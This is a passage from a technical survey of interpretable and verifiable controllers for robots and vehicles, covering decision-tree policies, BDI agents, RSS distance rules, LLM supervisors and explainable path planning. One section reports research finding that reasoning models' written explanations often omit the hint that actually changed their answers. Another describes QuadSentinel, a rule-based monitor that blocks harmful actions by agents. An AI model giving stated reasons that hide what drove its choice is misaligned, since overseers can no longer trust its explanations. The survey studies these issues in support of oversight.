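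Lengthening the paddle makes the task easier and requires no understanding of the policy. The added test is better evidence that readable policies are useful, because somebody had to find the bad decision in the tree to write it. The original network did not lose that game, although it may lose others that nobody has found. Copying the network into a tree introduced the fault, so a proof about the tree does not necessarily hold for the network. Supporters of this approach avoid the problem by deploying the tree instead of the network.

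The proof for cart-pole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, is much weaker. A tree with one test and two actions earned a perfect score, and Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole does not lean too far, but only for the first ten time steps and from starting states close to upright. The proof also replaces the true equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly vertical.

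The researchers then tried to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles upright. Neither the tree nor the network it copied was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. They did prove stability in a small region around the upright position for a different tree, copied from a conventional controller designed for stability.

No equations of motion were available for the real Atari game, so Bastani and colleagues could only check robustness, which is how far a state can shift before the policy changes its action. The check took under 3 seconds for each of five states with the 769-node tree. With a neural network at the same states, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The comparison supports the claim that trees are easier to check, but it doesn't show that the tree policy is safe, because a policy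 that chooses the wrong action over a wide range of states is also robust.

### Growing the trees of a team together

The obvious way to extend VIPER to several agents is to apply it to each one separately while networks control the others. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang et al., 2022) calls this version IVIPER. Each tree learns to cooperate with networks, but after deployment it has to cooperate with other trees, which make different mistakes.

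MAVIPER trains the trees as a group. The current trees control their agents together in the simulation, and the networks supply the correct actions as before. For each agent, the algorithm weights a state by the loss from that agent's worst action, averaged over what the other agents might do. It then adds one level to each agent's tree in turn, repeating until all the trees reach the maximum depth.

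Before adding a level to a tree, MAVIPER quickly completes the unfinished trees to predict, for each recorded state, which agents' finished trees will match their networks. In the experiments, it discarded a state if it predicted that more than one agent would get it wrong, because one agent's correct action helps little if its teammates fail. Each tree therefore uses its few tests on situations that the team as a whole can handle.

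Milani and colleagues compared the methods in three simulated games, each 25 steps long, with trees at most 6 levels deep. In physical deception, two defenders try to cover two targets while an adversary tries to reach the real target without knowing which one it is. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to spread out over three targets. In predator-prey, two slow predators chase two faster prey.

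The difference was largest for the defenders in physical deception. These are their average success rates against five kinds of adversary, with trees 4 levels deep:

| Defenders | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original neural networks | 0.89 |
| MAVIPER trees | 0.77 |
| IVIPER trees | 0.33 |
| Trees fitted once to recordings of the networks | 0.24 |
| Trees trained by reward, without networks (fitted Q-iteration) | below 0.01 |

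The trees help explain the result. MAVIPER's defenders usually each based their tests on a different target. IVIPER's defenders both mostly tested their position relative to the real target, so they failed to split up and made it easier for the adversary to guess which target was real. Anyone could see this difference by checking which inputs the trees used, which is a practical advantage of readable policies in a team.

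In predator-prey, the gap was smaller. MAVIPER's predators touched the prey 2.5 times per game on average, compared with 2.0 for IVIPER's and 3.9 for the networks'.

Milani and colleagues list verifiability among the advantages of trees, but their experiments measure only performance. Even in cooperative navigation, where the agents are supposed to avoid collisions, the main score is the distance between the targets and the nearest agents. A proof that the agents never collide would have to consider their trees jointly. Three trees with 64 leaves each allow up to 262,144 combinations of leaves at every step, which could remove much of their advantage over networks in verifiability.

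### Training a readable policy directly

Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, skip the copying step and train trees by reward from the start. Each leaf of their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees contains a short linear formula, so the tree can output a continuous quantity such as acceleration.

Continuous Control Trees get around the problem of thresholds by using two versions of each test. When the tree chooses an action, it tests one input at a time and follows one branch, exactly as it will after deployment. When the algorithm calculates how to improve the tree, it uses a smooth version in which every input has some influence. Earlier methods trained only the smooth version and simplified it afterwards, which sometimes made the tree perform terribly. In Lunar Lander, a game in which 200 points count as a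 successful landing, one such tree fell from 226 points to −452 when simplified. A Continuous Control Tree with 8 leaves and two inputs per formula scored 258. The largest network scored 299 but had 68,610 parameters, compared with the tree's 101.

Paleja and colleagues report that their trees match or outperform other methods by up to 33 per cent in driving tasks. That figure comes from a simulated multi-lane ring road, where the best tree scored 1,281 and three networks of different sizes scored 646, 1,012 and 1,240. The tree beat the networks' average by 33 per cent, but the best network by only 3 per cent. It is still impressive that such a small tree performed as well as any of the networks.

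Paleja and colleagues show that the time needed to check a tree's outputs for a given range of inputs grows only in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of inputs. An engineer could check, for example, that the car never accelerates hard when a person is within 5 metres. But the evidence that the driving policies themselves are safe comes from test drives, not from proofs.

On a simulated stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan, five trees of different sizes each completed ten drives without a collision or hard braking. But one four-leaf tree made 30 unsafe lane changes, while another with slightly longer formulas made none. Both are small enough to read, but ten drives are too few to show that even the better one is safe. As with ACAS Xu, checking the outputs alone would not rule out collisions. In all these tasks, the tree controls a single vehicle.

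Rules are another readable form. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) trains a two-layer network whose first-layer nodes behave like a logical "and" and whose second-layer nodes behave like an "or". After training, it rounds each weight to one of three values, meaning "must be true", "must be false" and "ignore". The rounded network translates directly into a logic program.

In one task, an agent has to go down a corridor and open three doors. The learned program has one rule for each action it uses:

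- Toggle the door if there is a closed door directly ahead.
- Move forward if there is a wall in the top right corner of the view.
- Turn right if there is no open door here, no closed door ahead, and the cell two steps ahead is out of sight.

The rule for moving forward, like a rule to stop at yellow floor tape, relies on an incidental feature of the environment. It presumably works because this corridor always has a wall in that corner, and it could fail in a wider one. But because the rule is readable, an engineer can see this dependence and replace it.

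Baugh and colleagues changed the task so that the agent had to toggle the goal instead of stepping onto it. They then edited the agent's rules by hand, adjusting the one for moving forward and adding one for toggling, and the agent solved the new task without further training. An ordinary network trained on the old task failed on the new one.

However, rounding the weights can change what the policy does. In blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.2 to 40.8 per cent after the conversion to rules. In a taxi game, the processed policies failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting positions. One corridor policy ended up recommending two actions at once. Any proof would therefore have to cover the final rules, not the original network. The published evaluation measures performance on tasks with only one agent.

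### Compressing a controller that already has a proof

Engineers can also start with the proof, as in the cruise-control example. A program first computes a safe controller as a table. dtControl 2.0, from Ashok and colleagues, then adds tests to a decision tree until each leaf contains only states for which the table allows the same actions. The tree behaves exactly like the table, so every guarantee carries over without a new proof.

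The engineer can guide the process by suggesting tests, rebuilding parts of the tree and watching a simulation of its decisions. Without such help, exact trees are often too large to read.

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) shows that a decision tree that copies a policy exactly can be much larger than necessary. Markov decision processes are models in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. For a robot crossing a three-dimensional grid, dtControl's exact copy of an optimal policy had 68 tests. The paper's method, OMDT, found a tree with 7 tests that performed equally well. The extra tests in dtControl's tree reproduced choices that did not affect the score.

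OMDT describes all trees of a given size and the whole decision process as one optimisation problem. A solver then searches for the tree with the highest expected reward, without copying an existing policy. Trees with at most 7 tests came close to the best possible policy in 8 of 13 problems.

The comparison also exposed a weakness in VIPER. On a slippery 12-by-12 grid with holes, where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, VIPER's small tree scored 0.19 and OMDT's scored 0.68. VIPER had used some of its few leaves to imitate the original policy in a part of the grid that the tree's own policy never reached, which left too few to avoid the holes along its route. Imitation works poorly when the tree is too small to represent the original policy, and a tree usually has to be small for people to read it.

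OMDT needs the full model, and its search time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Within two hours, it proved that its tree was the best of the permitted size in only 7 of the 13 problems, the largest of which had just 2,424 states.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) reports a method orders of magnitude faster than the previous best solver. The method rules out whole groups of policies at once and uses a solver to check whether a small tree can represent one of those that remain. It can also shrink an existing tree. In a model with 1.5 million states, it removed 90 per cent of a tree and reduced performance by 1 per cent of the optimum.

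A 1 per cent loss in performance can matter a great deal if performance means the probability of finishing safely. If the original controller succeeds with probability 0.999, a 1 per cent loss lowers that to 0.989, so the controller fails about 11 times as often. The method does compute the loss from the model, so the user knows how large it is. dtControl 2+ε, the 2026 successor to dtControl, also lets the user set a limit on the loss. The shorter tree still needs its own guarantee, because the one for the original table no longer applies in full.

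For a team, the tree may test the position of any robot, so, like the checked table for the doorway, it works only if every robot has access to the joint state.

### Easy to read and easy to prove are different things

Solvers can handle trees that are far too large for people to check. VIPER's 769-node tree has 385 leaves, and its tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, has 9,757 nodes. A person can still work out what the smaller tree will do in a given state, because a path contains at most 16 tests, but she can't work through all 385 leaves to see whether the policy ever does something dangerous.

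This suggests that the solver should search the whole tree and a person should examine the path it flags. Toy Pong shows that this approach can work, at least for a tree of 31 nodes. Repairing a larger tree is riskier, because a change near the top affects many leaves that nobody has read. The solver would have to check the tree again after every change, as it did in toy Pong.

A policy can also be easy to read but hard to verify. The cart-pole tree has only one test, but the solver needed linearised equations and a limit of ten steps to prove anything about it. The difficulty came from the physics and from the requirement that the pole stay up forever, and simplifying the policy would not remove either. Toy Pong was easier to verify, even with a tree ten times as large, because the ball moves in straight lines and keeps returning to the same region.

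A small policy also doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand the reasons for its decisions. One path in a Lunar Lander tree from Paleja and colleagues applies if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 m/s and the angular velocity is above zero. It then sets the main engine to 2.1 times the lander's angle plus 0.2. Anyone can calculate the thrust from this rule, but it is much harder to say why the threshold is −0.07 and not −0.2. In Paleja and colleagues' user study, people calculated a tree's outputs more accurately than a network's, which shows that they could follow the policy but not that they could tell whether it was good.

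A readable tree also needs a source of meaningful inputs. VIPER's Pong tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, not the pixels on the screen. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, since a proof needs a model with such variables anyway. But a robot with cameras usually gets the positions from another neural network. If that network misses a robot waiting at the doorway, the tree will follow the wrong path, even if people have read it carefully and solvers have checked it.

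## Dividing the controller into a reasoning layer and a certified layer

Engineers who divide the controller in two take advantage of the fact that people might ask why a lander landed where it did, but rarely need to know why it fired its engine at a particular thrust. The upper layer makes the slow decisions that people ask about, such as where to go and whom to let pass. The lower layer turns each decision into steering and braking many times a second, and provides the safety guarantee.

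Engineers divide the controller so that each layer handles the requirement it can meet most easily. Whether to join a convoy depends on a few yes-or-no facts, which a person can read and a program can check exhaustively. How hard to brake depends on distances and speeds, which control engineers know how to prove things about. Explaining every small braking adjustment would help nobody. Engineers can also replace one layer without repeating the proof about the other, as long as the two still exchange the same commands and reports.

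### Agents with beliefs, goals and plans

In one well-established version, the upper layer is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) defines beliefs as the agent's information about itself, other agents and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. It defines desires as the agent's long-term goals and intentions as the goals it is pursuing now. A belief here is just a stored entry, such as "robot 1 is waiting".

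Programmers write the agent's plans in advance. According to *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), each plan has a trigger, a context condition that must hold before the agent can use it, and a body of steps. The priority rule for the doorway would fit into a single plan. The trigger is the goal of getting through. The condition is that robot 2 believes the doorway is empty and has no belief that a lower-numbered robot is waiting. The body is the command "enter". The program keeps updating its beliefs from sensors and messages, looks for a matching plan, and carries out the next step, while the lower layer drives the robot.

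The program selects plans by checking beliefs and goals, so a log of both contains the actual reasons for each choice. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes how an algorithm can search such a log on request and select the beliefs and goals that belong in the explanation. In *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (2019), Koeman, Dennis and colleagues adapted a method for debugging agent programs so that ordinary users could question a robot in this way.

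If somebody presses the button while robot 2 is standing still, the explanation would be that robot 2 has the goal of getting through but believes robot 1 is waiting. This explanation is faithful by construction, even if robot 1 left long ago and the sensor is stuck. In that case, it shows the engineer which belief is false.

Complete explanations can get long, though. In an example from *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), an agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. The full answer to why it got its own card contains six factors for a three-action trip, even though the method already leaves out conditions that another of the agent's actions brought about.

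### What the platooning proofs cover

*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) argues that an agent of this kind should make an autonomous system's key decisions, because it can explain its choices and engineers can formally verify them. The most detailed test of the idea concerns platoons, convoys with a professional driver in the lead vehicle and automatic control in the others.

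*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) puts a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent above conventional speed and steering controllers in each vehicle. Vehicles in the platoon normally keep about 5 m apart. When another vehicle asks to join in the middle, the leader has the platoon open a gap of about 17 m and then sends its agreement. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane manually, and the automatic speed control brings the vehicle closer to the one in front. Automatic steering takes over once the distance between them is less than 20 m.

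The researchers treated each part of this system differently:

| Part of the system | Method | What they established |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle's decisions | Model checking of the agent's actual program, about 12 hours | Among other properties, the agent never starts a lane change unless it believes the leader has agreed |
| Coordination and timing | Model checking of a hand-built model with a leader and three vehicles, under 3 seconds | The leader agrees only after the gap is open, and joining takes 50 to 90 seconds |
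| Speed and steering control | Left to standard control engineering | Nothing new |

A model checker called AJPF checks the decisions by running the agent's program and exploring every combination of beliefs and messages the agent could receive. Each independent yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations, so ten inputs allow 1,024 at a single moment. This growth made it infeasible to check all the agents together this way.

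Kamali and colleagues therefore checked one agent at a time against a simplified version of everything else. This version drops all time limits, so a message that arrives within three seconds in the real system may arrive at any time. It allows everything the real system can do and more, so any property AJPF proves also holds with the time limits in place. For the timing check, they kept the clocks and reduced each agent to its inputs and outputs. They could combine the two results because none of their properties mixed beliefs with deadlines.

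The proof about decisions applies to the program that runs in the vehicle, which is more than most verification offers, but it covers only what the agent does given its beliefs. If a radio fault creates a false belief that the leader has agreed, the agent can start a lane change towards a gap that doesn't exist without violating any proved property. Kamali and colleagues therefore claim only that the agent never deliberately chooses an unsafe option.

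The verified program also lacks two procedures that a real platoon would need. One keeps the platoon safe when messages are briefly delayed, and the other dissolves it when the delay persists. They were left out because AJPF could no longer verify any property once they were added. Even a readable upper layer can therefore become too complex for the tools used to check it.

Dividing the system allowed a follow-up study, Kamali, Linker and Fisher's *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018), to add an automatic lane-change controller without repeating the AJPF verification. This was possible because the new controller exchanged the same messages with the agent as before. In the study's model, each vehicle reserves the stretch of road it occupies plus its braking distance. Before changing lane, it places a claim on the new lane, much like a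 turn signal, and may turn the claim into a reservation only if it overlaps with no other vehicle's.

They then proved that two vehicles' reservations never overlap, assuming that all vehicles follow this protocol and keep their distance from the vehicles in front and behind. Keeping that distance prevents most collisions in a convoy, but the proof only assumes it. Another part of the system has to determine how much distance is enough.

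### A readable rule for the following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns common-sense driving rules into mathematics. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed it in 2017, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Under RSS, a car must keep a safe distance, must not cut in recklessly, should give right of way instead of insisting on it, and must take care where its view is limited. It must also avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. Any kind of planner can propose manoeuvres, and the rules determine which are acceptable.

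A car that follows the rules is guaranteed not to cause a collision if the assumptions hold, but another driver may still run into it.

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2bᵣ) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes at only bᵣ, while the front car brakes at b_f from the start.

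Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², bᵣ = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels 10.25 m and speeds up to 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the gap must be at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m.

If the front car can actually brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m and the required gap grows to 45.4 m. In the worst case, a rear car that kept exactly 40.4 m would hit the stopped front car at about 6.3 m/s.

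After such a crash, an investigator can compare each number in the formula with the recorded data. The gap, the response time and the rear car's braking were as required, but the front car braked harder than 8 m/s². Because the rule is readable, the investigator can see which assumption failed, and a regulator can change it without retraining anything. The regulator can just as easily calculate that, with cars 5 m long, the change would reduce the flow in a full lane from about 1,590 cars an hour to about 1,430.

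By this formula, a platoon's gap of 5 m at 20 m/s would be far too small with the first set of values. But if both vehicles can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear one responds within 0.1 s, the minimum falls to 2.5 m. The short gaps are therefore safe only with well-matched brakes and a fast radio link, which makes the platoon's missing procedures for delayed messages seem more serious.

The filter at the German roundabout let learned policies push in ahead of circulating cars. RSS also has a rule for this kind of behaviour, but somebody still has to decide how much braking a car may force on another before it counts as taking the right of way. A written rule at least lets people debate that limit before the cars are on the road.

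### Language models as supervisors

A BDI agent can only follow plans that somebody has written. A language model is attractive for the upper layer because it can turn an instruction in ordinary words into a new plan. But language models are slow, may answer the same question differently each time, and sometimes give plausible wrong answers.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend using a language model as a slow supervisor. Every few seconds or minutes, the model sets a target or limit, and a fast controller with its own guarantee uses that value until the next one arrives. If a request to the model fails, the controller keeps the old value.

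They treat the language model's mistakes as disturbances, much as a control engineer treats gusts of wind. Suppose a controller sets a car's acceleration, in m/s², to half the difference between the target speed and the actual speed in m/s. If the language model sets the target 4 m/s too high, the acceleration is 2 m/s² too high. More generally, if the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the target, an error of size δ in the target changes the output by at most Lδ. If engineers have proved that the controller copes with disturbances of that size, it also copes with the language model's mistake.

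Du and Chan present this as a template for proofs, and identify the lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem. A proof that follows the template needs a limit on the model's error, which nobody can determine from the model itself. Engineers can impose a limit by rejecting targets outside a fixed range. Stability also doesn't guarantee safety, because a car that settles smoothly at 4 m/s above the proper speed is still stable.

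The survey's main claim is that guarantees weaken as the language model gets closer to the fast control loop. Du and Chan illustrate it with three systems:

| System | What the language model does | Time scale | Guarantee, according to Du and Chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | Writes code for industrial controllers, which other tools verify before use | Offline | Proof |
| SayCan | Proposes the robot's next skill, and a learned estimate of what is feasible filters the proposals | Seconds | Checks during operation |
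| RT-2 | Outputs the robot's movements directly | Under a second | Essentially none |

The pattern is plausible, because code can be checked for longer before it is installed than a movement that has to happen immediately. But three chosen examples can only illustrate it. Placing SayCan in the middle is also generous, because a learned estimate of whether a robot can complete a skill doesn't prove that the skill is safe.

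The claim applies only to guarantees about the model itself. If engineers put a shield or barrier filter below RT-2, the proof about the filter would still hold.

### Three checks at three different times

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that a system run by a language model needs three separate checks. Their example is a care robot told to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone during rest periods.

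- The user layer checks the plan against the instructions and written policies before the robot has looked at its surroundings. It rejects a plan that forgets the water.
- The operational layer checks whether the robot has approval to work in the current conditions. It blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is taking place, and limits the robot's speed in a badly lit corridor.
- The functional layer supervises the movements themselves. It makes the robot wait if a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm when it hands over the water.

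Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract, which guarantees a result as long as a stated assumption holds. The user layer's guarantee provides the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee provides the functional layer's.

The argument for separate checks is that the information they need becomes available at different times. Nobody can tell from the text of a plan whether room 15 is closed today or whether a resident will step out in front of the robot, which is a good reason not to rely on a filter that reads only the language model's output. The stronger claim, that three layers are the minimum, is partly a matter of definition, because a single component that performed all the checks successfully would count as three layers under the paper's definition.

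The contracts are probabilistic. Suppose the three layers meet theirs in 99, 98 and 99.9 per cent of tasks. In the worst case, their failures never coincide and the whole system is safe in 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.999 − 2 = 96.9 per cent of tasks. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the figure is 98 per cent. So two or three tasks in a hundred go wrong, whereas Fisher and colleagues cite a typical aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

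The paper also gives a second, supposedly tighter bound, which adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. As printed, the formula is wrong if all three layers can fail at once. Suppose they all fail together in 10 per cent of tasks and never otherwise. The formula then gives a 100 per cent probability that the system is safe, when the correct figure is 90 per cent. This case matters because Bensalem and colleagues warn that several layers may depend on the same language model and fail together.

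They also acknowledge that nobody yet has a sound way to estimate these probabilities. The standard statistical methods assume independent trials, but each step of a language model depends on what came before. Engineers would also have to estimate the probabilities again after every model update. The design covers a single agent, so it does not yet check messages from other robots.

### Turning written policies into rules

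In *QuadSentinel*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built and tested something close to the user layer for teams of software agents. A language model first translates written policies into logical rules. For instance, "Do not publish sensitive information" becomes a rule that "the information is sensitive" and "this action publishes it" must never both be true. Experts can review the rules before anyone uses them.

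During operation, QuadSentinel intercepts every message and action. One component updates the list of true facts, a second keeps a risk score for each agent, and a third tests the rules. A fourth, the referee, decides whether to block the action and writes a short reason. If an agent tries to post an access key to a public site, the facts that the post contains a key and that the site is public both become true, which violates the rule. The referee cites those two facts in its reason for blocking the post.

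On AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful tasks with harmless variants, QuadSentinel blocked 85.2 per cent of the harmful tasks and 2.3 per cent of the harmless ones. It added about a third to the running time. On a second set of web tasks in business software, it was correct in 93.6 per cent of cases, compared with 91.1 per cent for ShieldAgent, an earlier system that checks an agent's actions but not its messages.

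About one in seven harmful tasks on AgentHarm still got through, even though the rules are exact. Language models judge whether the facts are true, and the referee is also a language model. When Yang and colleagues had the system check every fact at each step instead of only the most relevant tenth, it caught no more harmful tasks, and false alarms rose from 2.3 to 7.4 per cent. Extra checks should not cause false alarms if the model judges facts reliably.

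In another variant, a single referee made the decisions, and no stronger model reviewed its refusals. It blocked every harmful task, but also 34.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Exact rules make it easier to see why the system blocked something, but they provide no safety guarantee if a language model decides whether they apply. In a robot, such rules would still need a certified layer underneath.

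### Where the layers meet

Suppose a language model directs robot 2 and reports that the robot is passing robot 1 on the left, while a barrier filter in the layer below has stopped it. The report may faithfully describe the plan, but the reason the robot isn't moving is in the filter's record. To explain what a divided system does, engineers have to combine both records and pass the filter's interventions up to the planner. The care-robot design includes a channel for this kind of feedback. If somebody has rearranged the furniture in room 18, the functional layer reports the obstacle and the user layer works out a new plan.

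The layers also need accurate information about their surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, support placing simple, conventionally engineered guards around opaque AI. But they point out that a guard for a self-driving car needs the positions of other vehicles, and that getting them usually requires machine learning. If a network estimates a gap at 45 m when it is really 35 m, the gap passes the first RSS calculation above even though the car is already too close. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different methods to perceive the same scene and restricting each system to narrow operating conditions.

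An upper layer can catch some of these faults. Fisher and colleagues propose giving the agent a description of how each component should behave. If a sensor normally sends 20 readings a second and drops to 10, the agent can stop relying on it and alert the operator. They admit that wrong readings that arrive on time are harder to detect.

Nvidia, which supplies carmakers, is working with both halves of the divided design. In January 2026, it presented Alpamayo, a family of driving models that write out their reasoning along with the path they plan. Nvidia says its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end neural network with a separate conventional safety stack. But it describes the large Alpamayo model as a teacher for smaller networks, so the written reasons may not come from the network driving the car.

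A model that explains its own decisions may still give false reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. These models date from early 2025 and were not controlling robots, so the figures may not apply to a current planner. But the robot that stops at yellow floor tape and displays "giving way to robot 1" fails in the same way, because its stated reason leaves out what made it stop.

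A language model and a BDI agent can both answer "why did you do that?" in plain English, but they differ importantly in how reliably the answer shows what produced the decision. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a decision is traceable only if its reasoning steps are a by-product of the computation itself. A BDI log meets this condition because the program checks the recorded beliefs to choose a plan. A language model's written reasoning can influence its answer, since each word depends on the words before it, but it may leave out something that influenced the answer more.

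One way to limit the problem is to give the language model less to decide. Du and Chan describe LLM+P, a system in which the model only translates a request into a formal planning problem and a conventional planner solves it. The planner's choices follow from the formal problem, so engineers can trace them without relying on the language model's explanations. The translation may still be wrong, but a person can compare it with the original request.

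## Deriving explanations from the formal model

If one group of engineers proves that a robot is safe and another writes the explanations it displays, the explanations can contradict the proof. Some researchers avoid this by computing both from the same formal model. To prove that two robots can never meet in a doorway, a model checker computes which states they can reach. An explanation taken from that calculation can't contradict the guarantee, because both describe the same model. If engineers correct the model, they can regenerate both.

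Explanations can be derived from the formal model even when the policy isn't readable. Compressing a verified controller into a decision tree also turns a formal model into something people can read, but the tree has to cover every state. An explanation can be much shorter because it only has to answer the question somebody asked. In the best case, the explanation is a proof that a person can check, so they don't need to trust the program that produced the plan.

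### Checking a plan from pictures

In air traffic control and warehouses for hazardous materials, a program often only proposes routes, and a human supervisor decides whether to use them. *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding* (Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020) looks for a way to convince the supervisor that the routes are free of collisions. Each robot has a start and a goal on a map of cells. No two robots may be in the same cell at the same step or swap cells. A drawing of all the routes is rarely enough to show that they are safe, because the lines can cross even if the robots pass the crossing at different times. A video shows the timing, but the supervisor would have to watch it very slowly to be sure.

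Almagor and Lahijanian cut the plan into time segments in which no two routes share a cell, and draw one picture for each segment. The supervisor then only has to check that no lines touch. Almagor and Lahijanian cite research on the visual cortex to argue that people can do this very quickly, but they don't test the pictures on supervisors.

Two robots share a 5 by 5 grid. Robot A crosses from left to right along the middle row. Robot B waits two steps, then crosses from bottom to top along the middle column. The table numbers A's cells from the left and B's from the bottom, so cell 3 is the centre of the grid for both.

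| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | – |
| Robot B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A is in the centre at step 2 and B at step 4, so they don't collide. To cut the plan, the algorithm extends the first picture until a robot enters a cell that another robot has already used in that picture. B does this at step 4, so the first picture covers steps 0 to 3 and the second covers steps 4 to 6. The first shows A's line along four cells of the row and B's line along the bottom two cells of the column. The second shows A in its last cell and B's line from the centre to the top. The lines don't touch in either picture.

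One picture is never enough, however long either robot waits, because both routes include the centre. A detour wouldn't help either if the robots can only move up, down, left and right, because any route from the left edge to the right edge cuts the grid in two, and a robot going from bottom to top has to use one of that route's cells.

Almagor and Lahijanian prove that this way of cutting always produces the fewest possible pictures for a given plan. But neither picture shows the moves between step 3 and step 4, so two robots could swap cells and collide at that moment without either picture revealing it. The method assumes that the plan contains no swaps, so a supervisor who looks at each picture separately is relying on the planner to have ruled them out. She can check this herself by comparing where the robots end one picture with where they begin the next.

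The pictures show that no two robots use the same cell during a segment, which is more than the plan requires. One robot can therefore fall behind without hitting another, as long as the whole team finishes the segment before any robot starts the next.

### The price of fewer pictures

One picture per step would explain any plan, but 50 pictures are hardly easier to check than a video. Splitting a finished plan into segments, with one picture for each, is fast, but *MAPS-X* (2020), which extends the idea to continuous movement, points out that this method can't guarantee a small enough number of pictures. The planner therefore has to search for a plan that needs only a few pictures.

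Almagor and Lahijanian prove that this search is NP-complete even for two robots, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Ordinary path finding for two robots is easy by comparison, because the planner only has to track their positions, which have 625 combinations on the 5 by 5 grid. To keep the number of pictures low, the planner also has to track which cells each robot has used in the current segment, which raises the upper limit to about 530 trillion combinations.

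These are some of the results on standard test maps of 32 by 32 cells:

| Map | Robots | Shortest plan | Plan with fewest pictures | Computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 4 | 2 pictures, 45 steps | 1 picture, 53 steps | 10.1 |
| Scattered obstacles | 8 | 4 pictures, 43 steps | 3 pictures, 53 steps | 12.9 |
| Rooms | 3 | 2 pictures, 46 steps | 1 picture, 76 steps | 0.1 |
| Rooms, other starts and goals | 4 | 2 pictures, 20 steps | 1 picture, 31 steps | 50.1 |

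In all 24 cases that Almagor and Lahijanian report, the search reduced the number of pictures by exactly one. For teams this small, it is usually simpler to take the shortest plan and divide it into segments. The results leave out runs that ran out of time or memory, so they provide little evidence about harder cases.

The search is more useful for larger teams. *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022) adapts an established planner that first finds a route for each robot separately. If two robots collide in a cell, the planner tries two alternatives, each of which bans one of the robots from that cell at that step and reroutes it. The adapted version treats a plan with too many pictures in the same way. It finds a cell that two robots both use within what could have been one segment, and bans one robot from that cell at the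 step when that robot was there.

The fastest variant treats every cell that another robot uses during a segment as blocked for the whole segment. For 30 robots on a 33 by 33 grid, it reduced the number of pictures from roughly 24 to 6 in about the same computing time as the ordinary planner. However, the routes were longer, and this variant may miss a solution that exists. A more thorough variant nearly always exceeded the five-minute limit on grids of this size.

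The number of pictures needed to explain a plan doesn't always measure how hard the plan is to explain. If ten robots follow one another through a corridor of 20 cells, the plan takes about 30 steps, and explaining it takes about 30 pictures because each robot keeps entering the cell that the one ahead has just left. If each robot waits until the previous one has left the corridor, about ten pictures are enough, but the plan takes about 200 steps. Yet most people would understand the convoy immediately from the words "they follow one another".

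### Asking why the team does not do something

Users may also ask why a sequence of events they expected didn't happen. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) answer such questions about learned policies in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*. In their main example, three robots have to fight a fire, remove an obstacle and rescue a victim. A user might ask why the team never has robots I and II clear the obstacle and then robot II put out the fire alone.

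The method translates the question into a formula of temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens when:

P>0 [ ◇ (obstacle by I and II ∧ ◇ (fire by II alone)) ]

The diamond means "at some point from now on" and ∧ means "and". The formula is true if there is a nonzero probability that robots I and II remove the obstacle and robot II later fights the fire alone. Tasks not in the question may happen at any time.

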